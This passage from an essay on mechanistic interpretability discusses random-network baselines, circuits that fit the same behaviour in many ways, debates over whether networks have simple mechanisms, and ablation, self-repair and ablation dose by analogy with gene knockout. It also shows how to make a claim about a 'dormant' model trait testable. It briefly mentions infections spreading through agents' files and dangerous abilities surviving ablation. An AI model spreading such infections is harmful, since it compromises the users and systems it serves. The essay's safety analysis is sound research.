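The test behind this conclusion is simple. If B random networks go through the same analysis, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A finding can also pass the test but turn out smaller than it first seemed. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. It explained about 45% of the variation at the input, before the first layer, and about 38% after random layers. In the last layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the random ones, so the trained model had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would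 suggest.

Even a method that avoids these false positives may leave too many explanations that fit the network's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

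*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains the cause with a smaller example. Suppose two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for every input, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because both have one unit. But if someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so the correct explanation contains both units.

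Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have several valid explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and they don't have to choose between them. Similarly, an explanation of a model might be good enough if it lets engineers predict and control the model. The networks were also tiny. Training one on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that a model with many tasks may have fewer of them. But the decline levelled off after four functions, and a small part of a larger digit-recognition network still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

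The pragmatic reply is reasonable when someone only wants to change a model's answer. It is weaker when someone claims that a model is safe because of the mechanism it uses, since two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may behave differently on a new one.

### Systems that may not come apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that neural networks have simple mechanisms to find. They note that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain decisions by tracking individual neurons. They also argue that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what those weights do, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous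 ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with examples of disappointing results. DeepMind researchers needed months to trace one ability in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

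The swap from Texas to California worked, and it explained one behaviour without compressing the whole model into a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore go too far when they conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". But a method that gives insight into a quarter of prompts is compatible with their view that much of a model's behaviour has no short explanation.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge of reductionism. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules alike, and a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism as much as a single neuron can. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend studying such patterns, and persona vectors are an example of this approach. The two sides therefore disagree less about mechanisms than about where to start looking.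 Starting with large patterns does not avoid the dead salmon problem, because a pattern that seems useful must still be compared with random ones.

### Falsifiability as part of the definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as part of the field only if it is falsifiable, concerns the model itself rather than the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the model, and gives a causal chain without gaps. They also require the steps in the explanation to match the activity inside the model layer by layer, not just its outputs. In the example with units A and B, the circuit with only A gives the right output but fails this requirement.

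They adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that some activity represents a property, and the "Texas" features can illustrate them. The activity must carry information about the property, so the features should be active when the prompt concerns Texas. The model must use that information, so suppressing the features should change the answer. The activity must also be able to be wrong, as when switching on "California" in a prompt about Dallas leads the model to name California's capital. The probe on film reviews met only the first condition.

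Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such explanations have limits. An account of one model's weights can miss behaviour that depends on tools, stored memory or other agents, including most of the infections that spread through agents' files. Methods also rest on assumptions. The design of a sparse autoencoder, for instance, relies on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this, and neither side has a proof.

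Williams and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "feature": a part of the network, and the property in the world that this part stands for. Comparing features to cells makes sense only for the first meaning, because something in the world, such as Texas, is not a building block of a language model. They also think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it is the one true division.

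### Gene knockout and ablation

The comparison between gene knockout and ablation is probably the most useful biological comparison in interpretability. A geneticist disables a gene and looks for a change in the organism, much as an interpretability researcher disables a component, often an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), and looks for a change in the model's behaviour.

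Geneticists learned long ago that a gene can matter even if deleting it has no visible effect. In 2002 Guri Giaever and colleagues reported that they had deleted nearly every gene in yeast, one at a time, and that fewer than a fifth were essential for growth in a rich medium. But when Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under hundreds of conditions, 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them.

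Removing a gene can also have no visible effect even when the gene matters under the tested condition, because something else makes up for its loss. A second gene may already do the same job, or the loss may trigger a compensating response. Andrea Rossi and colleagues found in 2015 that zebrafish with a mutated *egfl7* gene had mostly normal blood vessels, although blocking the gene's product by another method caused severe defects. Related genes had become more active in the mutants. Mohamed El-Brolosy and colleagues later traced such responses to the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene. When they removed genes in a way that left no RNA, the compensation disappeared.

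Kevin Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small in 2022. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They identified attention heads that copy the right name and called them name movers. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. They called these backup name movers.

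*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour for whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. One possible explanation was dropout, which might train a network to cope with missing parts, but the effect also appeared in models trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then measured it for each attention head in a Pythia model, over a million tokens of text:

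self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and removing it lowers the score by only 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, although it was usually incomplete.

An ablation that didn't account for self-repair would rate this head at 0.3, less than a third of what it contributes in the intact model. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The direct contribution helps explain where an answer came from. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know what the model does after heads are removed, because removing the most active ones may leave the ability largely in place.

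Geneticists deal with backups by deleting two genes at once, and Michael Costanzo and colleagues had made more than 23 million double mutants of yeast by 2016. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so larger models need a way to pick the candidates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests several ways of picking them on the task with Mary and John. Removing the name movers together with the eight known backups left the model correct 71% of the time. Removing the heads selected by two of the methods cut accuracy further, to 55% and 18%, but these removals least resembled the removal of the known heads. More damage therefore doesn't mean that a researcher has found the backups, because the removed heads may have been doing something else that the task needs.

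*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation called "self-repair" is always present, and that crude ablation makes it look like a response to injury, similar to the one in the zebrafish. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score, and a later component always subtracts 0.6 for each unit the head adds. Together they add 4. Removing the head lowers the score by 4 instead of 10, because the later component also stops subtracting 6. This makes the later component seem to have repaired a loss of 6.

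The "dose" of an ablation is how much it removes. Researchers can replace a head's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on another text. If the output is 10 on the prompt being studied, 6 on average and 9 on the other text, these methods remove 10, 4 and 1. Results from different kinds of ablation are therefore hard to compare unless researchers record the dose.

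Varying the dose, or how much of the head's output is removed, can distinguish a standing counterweight from a triggered repair. With a counterweight, reducing the output from 10 to 9 lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 1, so the later component offsets 60% of the loss, the same share as when the whole output is removed. A repair that begins only after serious damage would offset little or nothing at small doses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested this on four instruction-tuned models and GPT-2 Small, and concludes that the capacity to compensate is present before any damage.

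Part of the effect may not need a counterweight. Many language models rescale their activity to a standard length before producing an answer. Suppose that two heads each add 3 in the direction of the right answer, while other components add 8 in an unrelated direction. The total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling it to 1 leaves 0.6 in the answer's direction. Without one of the heads, the length is about 8.5 and the rescaled value is 0.35, whereas subtracting that head's contribution from 0.6 would give 0.3. Rescaling alone has offset about a sixth of the expected loss.

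The comparison with gene knockout is useful as a source of methods and warnings. It gives good reason to remove parts in combination, to test under many conditions, and to doubt that a part is unimportant just because ablating it has no effect. The zebrafish mechanism does not carry over, because a model with fixed weights has nothing like faulty RNA to trigger a change in its other parts. Engineers who build backup systems could have given much the same warnings, but geneticists had already worked out the experiments.

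### Rewriting "the trait lay dormant and was reactivated"

Suppose that a researcher uses this sentence about a language model that once had a liking for owls. The model named the owl in 60% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, the figure fell to 2%. After 50 further training steps on conversations about woodland walks, it rose to 35%. (All these figures are invented.)

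No result could contradict the sentence as it stands. If the owls had not come back, the researcher could have said that the trait was still dormant. The sentence also leaves open whether the woodland conversations revived an old preference or taught a new one. They could have taught a new one because people who talk about woods sometimes mention owls.

The rewriting starts with the measurement, which is the share of answers that name the owl, out of 1,000 answers to a fixed list of questions. The baseline is the base model's rate on the same questions, say 1%. The researcher decides beforehand that "dormant" requires a rate within two percentage points of the baseline.

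As controls, the researcher trains 20 copies of the base model on neutral examples for as long as the first model trained on owls, then gives them the same customer-service and woodland training. If woodland conversations are enough to produce a liking for owls, the controls will develop it too.

The test for random networks also works here. With 20 controls, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none reaches 35%. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the claim fails at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 controls, one reaching 35% by chance would not be enough to make the claim fail.

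| Words in the sentence | Measurement | Comparison | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the trait" | owl answers before the customer-service training | the base model | a rate no higher than the base model's |
| "lay dormant" | owl answers after that training | the base model | a rate above 3% |
| "was reactivated" | owl answers after 50 woodland steps | 20 control networks | any control that reaches the same rate |

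If the results hold, the sentence becomes "Fifty steps of training on woodland conversations raised the share of owl answers from 2% to 35%, higher than in any of 20 networks that had the same later training but no earlier preference for owls."

In this version, the first training left something behind that made the preference easier to bring back. This leaves open whether the preference itself stayed intact, because an overwritten one can also return quickly.

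A researcher who wants to keep using the word "dormant" has to look inside the model. Before the customer-service training, they could find the direction in the model's activity that best separates it from the controls on questions about animals. If the word is accurate, that direction should still be stronger in this model than in the controls after the training. Blocking that direction throughout the woodland training and the final questions should then keep owl answers near the controls' rate, while blocking a random direction of the same size should make little difference.

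If the owls return anyway, the researcher may have blocked the wrong direction, or another part of the network may have compensated. The researcher should therefore list in advance any further directions to block, such as the next two that best separate the model from the controls. If the owls return with all three blocked, the researcher should drop the word "dormant" and keep the plainer sentence.
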